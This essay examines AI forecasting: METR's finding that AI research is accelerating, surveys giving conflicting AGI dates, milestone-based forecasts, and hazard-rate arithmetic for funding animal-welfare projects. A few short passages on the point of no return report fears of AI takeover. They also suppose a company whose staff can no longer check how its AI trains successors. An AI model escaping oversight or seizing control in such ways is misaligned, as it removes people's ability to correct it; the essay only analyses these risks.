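METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses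 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

### A speed-up or an explosion

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks this evidence already meets a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy counts progress as "dramatic acceleration" when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it might meet the threshold very soon. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

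The "if" is the same condition as before, and one doubling in speed can't show whether AI research meets it. A company might double its pace once by adopting a very good tool, much as a firm does when it replaces typewriters with computers, and then continue at the new pace. Or the first doubling might make a second one come sooner. To show that the condition is met, at least two or three more doublings would have to follow, each taking less time than the one before.

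Linch thinks that the twofold figure understates what AI is doing, because AI speeds up research without directly supplying more chips or data. Genewein and colleagues use yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more investment and 3 times from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11. For one year to bring two years' gains while hardware and investment grew as usual, algorithms would have to become about 34 times as efficient. That is 3.2 years of normal progress in algorithms, and the research effort behind it would have to grow by even more because ideas get harder to find. This is evidence that AI is already a powerful researcher, as Linch says, but it is also a reason to doubt that the next doubling will be easy, since keeping the pattern going would need another large increase in research.

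Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the length of task that AI can do inside OpenAI and Google with what popular forecasts imply. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from test scores implied tasks 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. The AI 2027 scenario implied tasks 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds that METR's estimate of the research speed-up puts the world several months ahead of AI 2027. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat test scores as a measure of real work. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because a company could get a lot more research done by running many agents that handle only short tasks and having people combine the results.

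Public test scores can also be read in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The second line starts with a one-off jump, then climbs two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves fitted each measure about as well, so the data don't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Hanson and Kremer left much the same question open with data covering two million years, compared with three years for the test scores.

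A single impressive model is even harder to interpret. When Anthropic's Mythos came out well above the trend, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that it might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of computing, which brings forward gains that would have come later. On one estimate, Mythos had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person about 40 hours, but the longest task in the test took only 30. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. An explosion would make them harder still to measure, because researchers would need to keep building harder tests in less time. Cotra's extrapolation is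 simpler to test, because it would put superintelligence no later than November 2027.

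## What a single arrival date does to a forecast

In spring 2026, the median expert on one forecasting panel expected AGI in 2050, more than two decades after the date Cotra's extrapolation gives for superintelligence. Some of that gap comes from real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. But people also use one date for several events that could happen decades apart, and the best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much difference this can make.

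### Two medians for what sounds like one event

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

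The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better than people, they could presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Each researcher saw only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, participants in earlier surveys also gave much later dates for occupations.

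*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats the later date as a forecast of economic deployment as well as ability. But "fully automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not any employer has adopted them. It seems more likely that the two phrases bring different things to mind, perhaps a long list of test questions for "every task" and surgeons and plumbers for "all occupations".

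Both medians were also unstable. In a survey of 738 researchers fourteen months earlier, they had been 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the first moved by 13 years and the second by 48. Anyone who remembered only "2047" would have missed the 10% chance by 2027, which could matter more to a cautious planner than the median.

Even the curve for a single question depends partly on the analyst. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a continuous curve to each set of answers and chooses how to combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, noted that individual researchers disagreed a lot, so the combined median is not a date that the field had agreed on.

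### A newer date and its small print

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a more recent forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system had to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

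Each part of this definition can move the date. A system would not count, however capable it was, if a company kept it for its own use or if it cost six times as much as a person to do the same work. A footnote gives a different standard, beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.

The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and for the year this would happen if it did. It didn't ask directly when AGI would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and a date of 2047.

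Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. An expert who held all the median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. That chance would not reach 50% until about 2057 or 2058, assuming it rises steadily between the published dates.

The 2050 date and the earlier survey's 2047 came from different people answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show that AGI had receded by three years. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues explain that a platform has to settle its questions by criteria someone can check, which makes the target narrower than most ideas of AGI and probably makes the dates earlier. Metaculus has "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI, and some criteria include robotics. An AI that had taken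 over most office work could fail those because it couldn't handle physical objects.

Sarma and colleagues also mention a possible bias in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast. The evidence is thin, but the forecasts of 2047 and 2050 were both made 24 years ahead. The 2022 median of 2060 was 38 years away, so the pattern doesn't fit every forecast.

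Using the panel's own votes to settle a question has already caused one dispute. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, the institute reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say the state of AI best matched the rapid scenario. An expert could be certain of that 23% and still think the scenario had almost no chance of coming true. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

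### Three milestones and one project

Suppose a charity starts training people for remote office jobs, and its first graduates will look for work at the end of 2032. A forecaster considers three milestones, starting from the end of 2026. All the numbers are invented.

| Milestone | Median date | Chance by the end of 2032 | What it would mean for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | End of 2029 | 75% | The jobs may still exist, but perhaps not for long |
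| AI can do most remote work | End of 2035 | 37% | Graduates will struggle to find the jobs they trained for |
| AI can sustain itself without people | End of 2044 | 21% | People may no longer decide what happens to the project |

To sustain itself, AI would need to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. For simplicity, the forecaster assumes that each milestone's chance of arriving, if it hasn't already, stays the same from year to year. The chance that humans still run AI research halves every three years, so it falls to 25% after six.

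If the forecaster gave only an "AGI date", it might be 2029, 2035 or 2044, depending on which milestone they meant. The charity might cancel the project if it heard the earliest date and go ahead if it heard the latest, even though the forecaster's beliefs were the same. Averaging the dates gives 2036, a year when the forecaster doesn't expect anything in particular to happen. The most relevant number for the project is the 37% in the middle row, which leaves a 63% chance that most of the jobs will still be there.

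A single date also hides the time between milestones. If they arrive in the order shown, there is a 25% chance that none has arrived by the end of 2032 and a 21% chance that all three have. The remaining 54% is the chance that the graduates start looking for work after AI has taken over AI research but before it can sustain itself. This is the most likely of the three outcomes, and a forecast that divides time into before and after AGI leaves it out.

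The median for a single milestone can mislead too. Another forecaster might give the same median for remote work, the end of 2035, but be certain that the change will come between the start of 2034 and the end of 2037. That forecaster would see no chance of it happening before the first graduates finish, compared with 37% for the original forecaster.

The milestones are probably linked, so the charity should not treat the rows as independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If AI took over AI research in 2028, the charity would have good reason to move the other two dates earlier, but how much earlier would depend on the remaining obstacles.

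The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, already forecasts milestones separately. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) dates the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI.

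They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this second step because METR's evidence concerned AI research, and AI may also need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Someone who already expected this bottleneck to stall progress would therefore have little reason to change their mind. Tadepalli has not shown that progress will stall, and admits to not having thought nearly enough about the bottleneck. But Tadepalli is right about what METR measured, and the objection would be difficult to state if both milestones were called AGI.

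### Whether AGI is worth forecasting at all

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and call it a "family of related concepts". One could reasonably object that a date for AGI therefore doesn't identify any particular event.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts can still be useful without predicting a single event. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Officials could likewise prepare for several versions of advanced AI, including one that arrives very soon. Sarma and colleagues also find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions and methods, so the trend holds even though the term "AGI" is vague. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because survey respondents, modellers and people who bet on AI read much of the same news.

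A forecast that gives a single date for AGI treats three stages as one. A capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products, and later it has a measurable effect on jobs, security or the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right.

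The stage to watch depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-designed weapons may need to act once the capability exists, because a single user could do great harm. A ministry that retrains workers can wait for evidence from the labour market, because acting too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several measures at once, such as the length of tasks AI can complete alone, scores on private tests, and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. None of these is reliable enough by itself. Test scores can rise because the answers have leaked into the training data, and researchers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. In one trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

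### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date planners most need is the point of no return, when they can no longer influence the outcome, rather than the arrival of AGI. People might lose their chance to steer AI while it still falls short of every common definition of AGI, just as a chess player can make the losing move long before checkmate.

Suppose a group expects AGI in 2032 and plans to finish a set of safety standards in 2031. In 2029, the leading company gives its AI systems so much control over research that its staff can no longer check how the systems train their successors. If those systems have a serious flaw, the standards may come two years too late, even though the group was right about when AGI would arrive.

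One reader of AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed either of the survey's milestones. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a possibility of AI takeover within six to twelve months and wanted developers to pause until alignment and security were much better. A model that took over before its developer released it commercially would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which requires commercial availability.

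This is a strong argument for asking what a date is for, but the point of no return is even harder to identify than AGI. People might recognise it only afterwards, if at all. They might give up useful work because they wrongly think it has passed, or never start anything slow because they always think it is a year away.

The point of no return can also come at different times for different people. A campaigner may lose influence when a parliament passes a law that is hard to change, while an engineer inside an AI company can still affect how it trains the next model. It could also come well after AGI if people kept control of the systems. Kokotajlo's argument gives planners a reason not to assume that they have until AGI to act, but showing that they have less time would require separate evidence.

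### Most forecasts were too slow

These problems with dates are not a reason to expect slow progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

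| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's, for the FrontierMath test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's, for the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters', for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most about both tests. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

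The panel that forecast AGI for 2050 was also cautious about the near future. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at just over three hours.

Eighteen months is a short record, and the misses aren't independent. Todd says many of his early forecasts were too low because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. One mistake about that trend could make a forecaster wrong about several tests at once. The size and direction of the errors also varied by subject. AI was decades ahead of expectations in mathematics, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress overall was about 65% as fast as in AI 2027, the most aggressive scenario, a figure later revised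 to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasts can be specific even though the term AGI is vague, so that vagueness is a poor excuse for waiting. Todd could see that his forecast was wrong because it named a score on a particular test, FrontierMath, and a year. A forecaster who had said only that AGI was decades away could have seen the same results without having to revise anything.

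## How a dividing line changes which actions look worthwhile

Animal advocates have gone further than most people in using AI forecasts to decide what to fund, and they have published much of their reasoning. Many of their campaigns are slow. A Polish company that promised in 2018 to stop using eggs from caged hens might have had until 2025 to do it, and hens benefit only for as long as the company keeps its promise after that. The value of winning such a promise therefore depends heavily on how long advocates expect it to matter.

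### Two eras

In July 2025, two people who mostly work on AI published advice for Anima International, a charity that campaigns for farmed animals. They had spent about three days on it and considered their conclusions tentative. They divided the future into a "normal(ish)" era, which people can picture by adjusting today's world, and a "transformed" era, which would look extremely alien. The advisers thought advocates should count any effect after the shift as worth about zero unless they have a specific reason to expect it to last into the transformed era.

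The advisers used this binary division of time as a simplification. They thought the world would probably grow stranger gradually, that farming might change faster or slower than other things, and that it might not even make sense to talk about a single shift. For calculations, they recommended a yearly penalty for the chance that a piece of work becomes obsolete. They also suggested a cruder rule of ignoring any benefit more than ten years away.

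Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, lists several ways to respond to AI. One is to focus on immediate results rather than results five or more years away. Harris thinks this makes sense for advocates who believe that nobody can predict AI's effects, or that nobody can influence them. Such advocates would have to be wary even of corporate campaigns, many of which take three to five years to make a difference.

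A five-year limit greatly reduces the counted benefits of even fast projects. Harris's example of quick work is the Shrimp Welfare Project, which promotes more humane slaughter on shrimp farms. One reader of the 2025 advice estimated that it takes about 19 months to turn a donation into a working stunning machine. If the machine is then useful for ten years, a funder with a ten-year limit would count 8.4 of those years, and a funder with a five-year limit would count only 3.4.

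Harris was least optimistic about this option. Turning to quick improvements may reduce the chance that factory farming largely ends before transformative AI arrives, and Harris thinks ending it would matter far more in the long run. That is a reason to consider what the world will be like when the transition comes, as well as how much good a project does beforehand.

### Thirty-seven years or nine

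The yearly penalty is a hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that something still in force, such as a law or a pledge, stops mattering. As an example, the advisers cited *Cost effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, in which Šimčikas guessed that cage-free pledges had a 1.5% chance per year of becoming irrelevant until 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150, and 1% after that. The possible causes included human extinction, the collapse of society, meat grown without animals, and animals bred not to suffer.

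The advisers estimated that pledges stayed relevant for a median of 37 years under this schedule, and nine years under an alternative that they thought accounted better for AI but did not strongly endorse. They gave a flat 10% a year as a simple version of such a penalty. If they used that rate to get nine years, the two figures measure different things.

| Yearly chance that pledges stop mattering | Years until the chance that they still matter falls to half | Expected number of years that they matter |
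|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, then 2.5%, then 1% (Šimčikas) | 37 | 51 |
| 10% throughout | 6.6 | 9 |

The last column adds up the chance that a pledge still matters in each future year. At 10% a year, the sum is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or nine. A true median of nine years would require a hazard of about 7.4% a year. Comparing 37 with nine would make AI appear to reduce a pledge's value by a factor of about four, but using the same measure for both gives a factor of between five and six.

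However, neither column shows how much good a pledge does, because some companies would have stopped using cages anyway. Advocates whom Šimčikas consulted guessed that the European Union might ban cages with a deadline of around 2055. Suppose for simplicity that a pledge brings the change forward by exactly thirty years. It would then do about 24 years of good under Šimčikas's schedule and 8.6 under the flat 10%. The AI adjustment now divides its value by less than three, because many of the years it removes are years in which the hens would have been out of cages regardless. (Šimčikas's own estimate, which lets the chance of reform rise gradually, was 26 years.)

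These figures have little support. Šimčikas relied partly on intuition and partly on Metaculus forecasts that people would kill about as many chickens for meat in 2052 as they do now, but only 12% as many in 2122. A comment on Šimčikas's article mentions firmer evidence about ordinary times, an analysis of more than 800 US state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. Passing a policy raised by more than 40 percentage points the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. The risk of a policy ending was also much lower in later years, so policies that survived their early years tended to last.

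Pledges can fail even when AI plays no part. *EA organisation updates thread April 2026* (2026) reports that companies in Britain had withdrawn from the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for chickens raised for meat. It also reports that the supermarket chain Aldi had kept its 2016 promise to go fully cage-free in Poland.

A flat hazard rate is also an odd way to represent AI. At 10% a year, there is a 41% chance that a pledge stops mattering within five years, which is too high for someone who expects little to change before 2035 and a great deal soon afterwards. A low hazard rate that rises sharply in the mid-2030s might fit that view better. The ten-year cut-off is closer to what some people believe about AGI because it puts the whole loss at the transition, but it wrongly treats the date as certain.

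### The same projects under both methods

The difference between a cut-off and a hazard rate is easier to see in a formula that covers both.

value = sum over years of *b*(*t*) × [*S*(*t*) + (1 − *S*(*t*)) × *k*]

Here *b*(*t*) is the benefit a project would bring in year *t* if the world stayed much as it is, *S*(*t*) is the chance that the shift has not happened by then, and *k* is the share of the benefit that remains after the shift. A funder who expects a sharp shift on a known date sets *S* to 1 before that date and 0 after it. A funder who uses an annual hazard rate of 10% sets *S* to 0.9 in the first year, 0.81 in the second, and so on.

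Suppose project A brings a benefit of 1 unit a year in years 1 to 5. Project B costs the same but brings nothing until year 11, then 5 units a year through year 20.

| Assumption | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| No transition | 5 | 50 |
| Certain transition after year 10, nothing survives it | 5 | 0 |
| 10% chance each year, nothing survives it | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| 10% chance each year, a tenth of the benefit survives it | 3.8 | 14.2 |

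B is worthless under the cut-off but nearly three times as good as A under the hazard rate, even though the second funder doesn't expect AI to take longer. At 10% a year, there is an even chance of a transition within 6.6 years, which is earlier than the first funder's date. But there is also a 35% chance that the transition won't have happened after ten years, and a 12% chance that it won't have happened after twenty. B's benefits are large enough to make it worth funding on those chances.

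The ranking of A and B is also very sensitive to the cut-off date. If the line falls after year 12 instead of year 10, B scores 10 and beats A. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive often shift by much more than two years.

A hazard rate can also favour quick work if it is high enough. With these numbers, a funder should choose A over B if they believe the yearly chance of a transition exceeds about 17.6%, which is equivalent to a roughly even chance of one within three and a half years.

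Most funders are unsure which hazard rate to use, and this uncertainty favors the slower project, B. Suppose a funder considers two views equally likely, based on the ends of Dupuis's range. One gives an even chance of a transition within three years, and the other gives an even chance within fifteen. B is worth 1.7 on the first view and 24.6 on the second, so its expected value is about 13. If the funder averaged the two hazard rates before calculating B's value, the result would be only 6.7. This is too low because nearly all of B's value comes from the possibility that change is slow, and the average rate understates how much of the old world would remain in that case.

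The numbers are invented, and B promises ten times as much as A. If it promised only twice as much, A would be the better choice at a hazard rate of 10% a year. Using a hazard rate allows a large enough benefit to make up for a long wait, which the cut-off never does, but it doesn't show that slow projects are generally better.

### What could survive the shift

In all but one row of the table, none of the benefit lasts past the transition. The advisers defended this assumption partly by arguing that the world could change so much that today's campaigns would no longer have any effect. In a radically different economy, McDonald's might not keep a pledge about eggs, and McDonald's or eggs might no longer exist.

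One reader disagreed and described six ways the world might look in 2050. In three of them, the McDonald's pledge no longer mattered, because there were no physical humans, food had changed completely, or people no longer wanted McDonald's. The pledge still mattered in the other three, where the world had changed radically but kept McDonald's, AGI had turned out to be about as important as the internet, or AGI had not arrived. The reader didn't see why the first three were obviously more likely.

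Of the three outcomes in which the pledge still matters, the last two belong in *S* because the old world largely continues in both. Only the first, a transformed world that still has McDonald's in it, is a reason to raise *k*. The advisers accepted that pledges needed no large discount if AGI resembled the internet, so the two sides disagreed about *k* mainly because they disagreed about what McDonald's would do after a transformation.

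One of the advisers made a good case that advocates shouldn't assume the value of McDonald's cage-free pledge would stay the same after AGI. Companies already felt justified in abandoning such pledges when egg prices rose by about 40%, and the upheaval of the whole world order would give them a much better excuse. The adviser did not claim that McDonald's would definitely drop its pledge. But if McDonald's could run without any human workers, someone would probably also have found a more profitable way to produce food than keeping hens in cages. McDonald's might then keep the pledge without it helping any hens.

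Another reader thought the opposite mistake was possible, because a cage-free pledge could survive the transition and still make no difference afterwards. If people become much richer, they may stop caring about the difference in price and buy cage-free eggs without any campaign.

The advisers also argued that an effect could survive and do harm. Suppose advocates persuade an AI company to give its systems firm views about how farmers should treat animals. If farming would otherwise have disappeared because it was no longer profitable, the systems might keep farms going in order to run them kindly. Or suppose a declaration protects every animal's genetic structure from disruption. This sounds friendly to animals today, but it could stop people from breeding farmed animals that feel less pain. A *k* of zero can therefore mean that good and bad effects roughly cancel out, even if both are very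 large.

This matters most for advocates who justify a project by how long the future could be. Suppose that a project brings a benefit of 1 a year for a thousand years, and that the hazard is 10% a year. If nothing survives the shift, the project is worth 9. If 1% of the benefit survives, it is worth about 19. If the lasting effect is equally small but harmful, with a *k* of minus 1%, the project is worth slightly less than nothing. So people whose estimates of *k* differ by two percentage points could disagree about whether to start the project, even though nobody can measure *k*. The advisers sensibly wanted a concrete reason to expect that an attempt to influence the far future would have a good effect, but they didn't reject every such attempt.

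Advocates disagree about what that future would be like for animals. In March 2026, participants in the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* voted on whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. A commenter on *AGI & Animals* (2026) saw a small majority for "disagree" in the final vote but also a lot of uncertainty, with one cluster of people mostly disagreeing and another slightly agreeing.

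*On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* (2026) argues that advocates should stop looking for projects that do some good, or at least no harm, in every plausible future. The futures differ too much, and anyone who wants a project to work in all of them will feel pressure to invent reasons why it would turn out well even where it does damage. Instead, advocates could concentrate on a few futures that many forecasters take seriously and that make it clear what to do, such as one of great abundance, or one in which a small group of humans seizes power but leaves the world recognisable. They would then ignore futures too strange to influence.

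In the formula, this means using a separate *k* for each kind of future instead of one average for the whole period after AGI. A campaign to make farming kinder might have a high *k* in a recognisable dictatorship and a *k* of zero in a world without farms. Using separate values is an improvement, but a charity still has to multiply each *k* by the probability of that future, because the futures that are easiest to plan for may not be the most likely.

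### "No plausible middle ground"

Some advocates think all of this underestimates how strange the future will be. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens, 2026) argues that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows down because it hits a natural limit or because people choose to stop until they know how to make AI safe. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the world radically weird, with digital minds and machines that copy themselves across space. Dickens finds it implausible that transformative AI would arrive and factory farming would persist.

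The argument depends on AGI being general. Dickens says that AGI would be better than people at campaigning and policy as well as at research. This conflicts with a common assumption among advocates, who often expect AI to speed up research on growing meat without animals and think they will then need skilled campaigners and lobbyists to get it past hostile farmers and regulators. Even if AI never got beyond the level of a very capable person, Dickens expects that unemployment would approach 100% and that the current political system would probably disappear. On this view, it makes little sense to expect AI to transform meat production but leave the meat lobby as powerful as it is now.

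This is a fair criticism of plans that assume one part of the world will change while the rest stays the same. But Dickens moves quickly from what AI could do to what would happen to laws and companies. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to adopt even very capable AI slowly, could presumably imagine a middle ground easily.

The two-future view also supports quick projects less than it seems to. Suppose that AI progress either stalls for good or transforms the world between years 5 and 10, and that nothing survives the transformation. Project A scores 5 in both futures. Project B scores 50 if progress stalls and 0 otherwise, so B is the better bet whenever the chance of a stall is more than 10%. If that chance is 30%, B is worth 15, which is more than it was worth with a steady hazard of 10% a year. B is worth more here because the old world continues indefinitely in Dickens's first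 future, whereas under a steady hazard its chance of surviving keeps falling toward zero.

Dickens might not object to this. In reply to a comment, Dickens said that traditional animal advocacy made sense for someone who expected AGI to take a long time or to be too unpredictable to plan for. Dickens was criticizing advocates who accepted that AI would be revolutionary but planned as though it would affect only technology.

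### A higher discount rate

Another advocate argued in March 2026 that transformative AI was not a decisive reason to abandon slow projects. Long projects were already risky because they depend on conditions such as funding, political stability and government concern for the environment lasting for many years. In this advocate's view, AI adds to these risks, which raises the discount rate but does not rule out everything past a certain date.

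The older risks can be large on their own. Suppose a project needs five conditions to hold for fifteen years, and each has an independent 98% chance of surviving any given year. The chance that all five last is about 22%. A further 10% yearly risk from AI reduces it to between 4% and 5%. AI makes the project's prospects much worse, but most of the risk of failure existed without it. A charity that had never asked whether its conditions would last fifteen years would have had a flawed plan even without AI.

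The advocate guessed that AI had made short-term projects perhaps three or four times as attractive as before, relative to medium-term ones. Projects A and B happen to fit this estimate. B is worth ten times as much as A if there is no transition and 2.8 times as much with a 10% yearly hazard, so the hazard makes A 3.6 times as attractive relative to B. A change that large should alter many close decisions, but a project that was ten times better than the alternative would still be ahead.

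In one calculation, the advocate overvalued slow projects. The advocate noted that few people put the chance of no very significant change over ten years below 10%, and concluded that a slow project is the better choice if its potential benefit is more than five times that of a quick one. At a 10% chance, the benefit would have to be more than ten times as large. Five times is enough only if the chance is above 20%.

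Keeping a slow project alive also has option value, because the work can continue if circumstances turn out to be favourable. The advocate gave the example of Wild Animal Initiative, which works on wild animal welfare and has a horizon of fifteen years or more. If its funding ended and the field closed, the loss would be significant even if its work had only a 10% chance of still being relevant over the next twenty years.

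Project B shows why. It is worth 10.2 at the start, but if five years pass without a transition, its remaining value rises to 17.3 because the uncertain early years are over. A funder who had paid a small amount to keep it going could then expand it, while one who had dropped it might have to start over. The option adds value when the funder can pay a little now and decide on the rest later, after learning more. If the funder had to pay for the whole project at the start, adding the option's value would count the same benefit twice, as the advocate worried, because the expected value already includes the chance that the work stays relevant.

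The advocate stated that the whole argument does not apply if there is at least a 90% chance that AI will change everything relevant to animal welfare within twenty years. A 10% yearly hazard puts that chance at 88%, so the example is close to the limit. The calculation still favours B there only because B's promised benefit is so much larger.

Some people would choose the quick project even after accepting the arithmetic, because they dislike giving money to something that will probably make no difference, however large the possible benefit. A funder may reasonably have this preference about risk, but it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. It would also count against a medical research project with the same 5% chance of success.

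### Whether a line changes behaviour by itself

In the formula, a boundary matters only if it changes the chances or benefits assigned to each year. Psychologists have tested whether boundaries in time also affect people when nothing important changes at them. In *The Categorization of Time and Its Impact on Task Initiation*, Tu and Soman (2014) proposed that people sort future dates into those that are like the present and those that are not, and are more willing to start a task when its deadline is in the first group.

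Their best-known study involved 295 farmers in rural India. Each farmer heard about a savings account that would add 20% to his contributions if he put in at least 5,000 rupees within six months. Some heard the offer in June 2010, with a deadline in December, and others heard it in July, with a deadline in January 2011. An early draft, *The Effect of Duration Markers on the Decision to Commence a Task* (2012), reports that 31% of farmers with the December deadline opened an account on the spot (49 of 159), compared with 8% of those with the January deadline (11 of 136). The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Getting People To Get Things Done*, a summary of the published version, puts the December figure at about 32%.

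Both groups had six months, and Tu and Soman noted that the farmers' finances didn't differ much between December and January. But the two groups also received the offer in different months. If farmers were busier or had less cash in July than in June, that might explain part of the gap.

The follow-up studies dealt with some of this. One asked a hundred students to imagine a four-hour data-entry job due in five days and rate when they would start, from 1 (definitely now) to 9 (definitely later).

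| Imagined date today | Deadline | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 29 April | 3.60 |
| 25 April | 30 April | 3.84 |
| 26 April | 1 May | 6.12 |
| 27 April | 2 May | 6.08 |

Moving the deadline by a day made almost no difference unless it crossed into a new month. The researchers printed the dates in large, colourful type to make the boundary obvious, so the effect may be smaller when people aren't looking at a calendar.

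In another study, 130 MBA students considered a consulting project that would take about twenty hours. The boundary was a formal dinner, a major event in their year. Students with a ten-day deadline averaged 2.55 on the same scale if the deadline fell before the dinner and 5.69 if it fell after. Those with twenty days and a deadline before the dinner averaged 3.97, so they were keener to start than students with ten days and a deadline after it. This study has a timing problem too, because the researchers asked one group 25 days before the dinner and the other only five days before, when the students may have been busy with other things.

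A study of sixty MBA students is probably the cleanest of the set, because only the description of the boundary changed. All the students imagined leaving on the 20th of the month for a beach trip that their employer would pay for. The researchers told some that the employer would fund trips before the 25th, and the others that it would fund trips after the 15th. When the students chose whether to buy insect repellent immediately or decide later, 69% of the first group bought it, compared with 39% of the second.

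Tu and Soman also tested whether a boundary makes any event feel further away. Students rated how distant a dental appointment seemed when it was four days off, either from Monday to Friday or from Friday to the following Tuesday. Their own appointment felt further away when it fell in the next week (6.42 on a nine-point scale) than when it fell in the same week (4.63). When the appointment was a bus driver's, the week made no significant difference. Tu and Soman concluded that a deadline on the near side of a boundary prepares people to act, which makes the deadline seem closer. That explanation applies only to people's own plans, because they don't prepare to act on a stranger's appointment.

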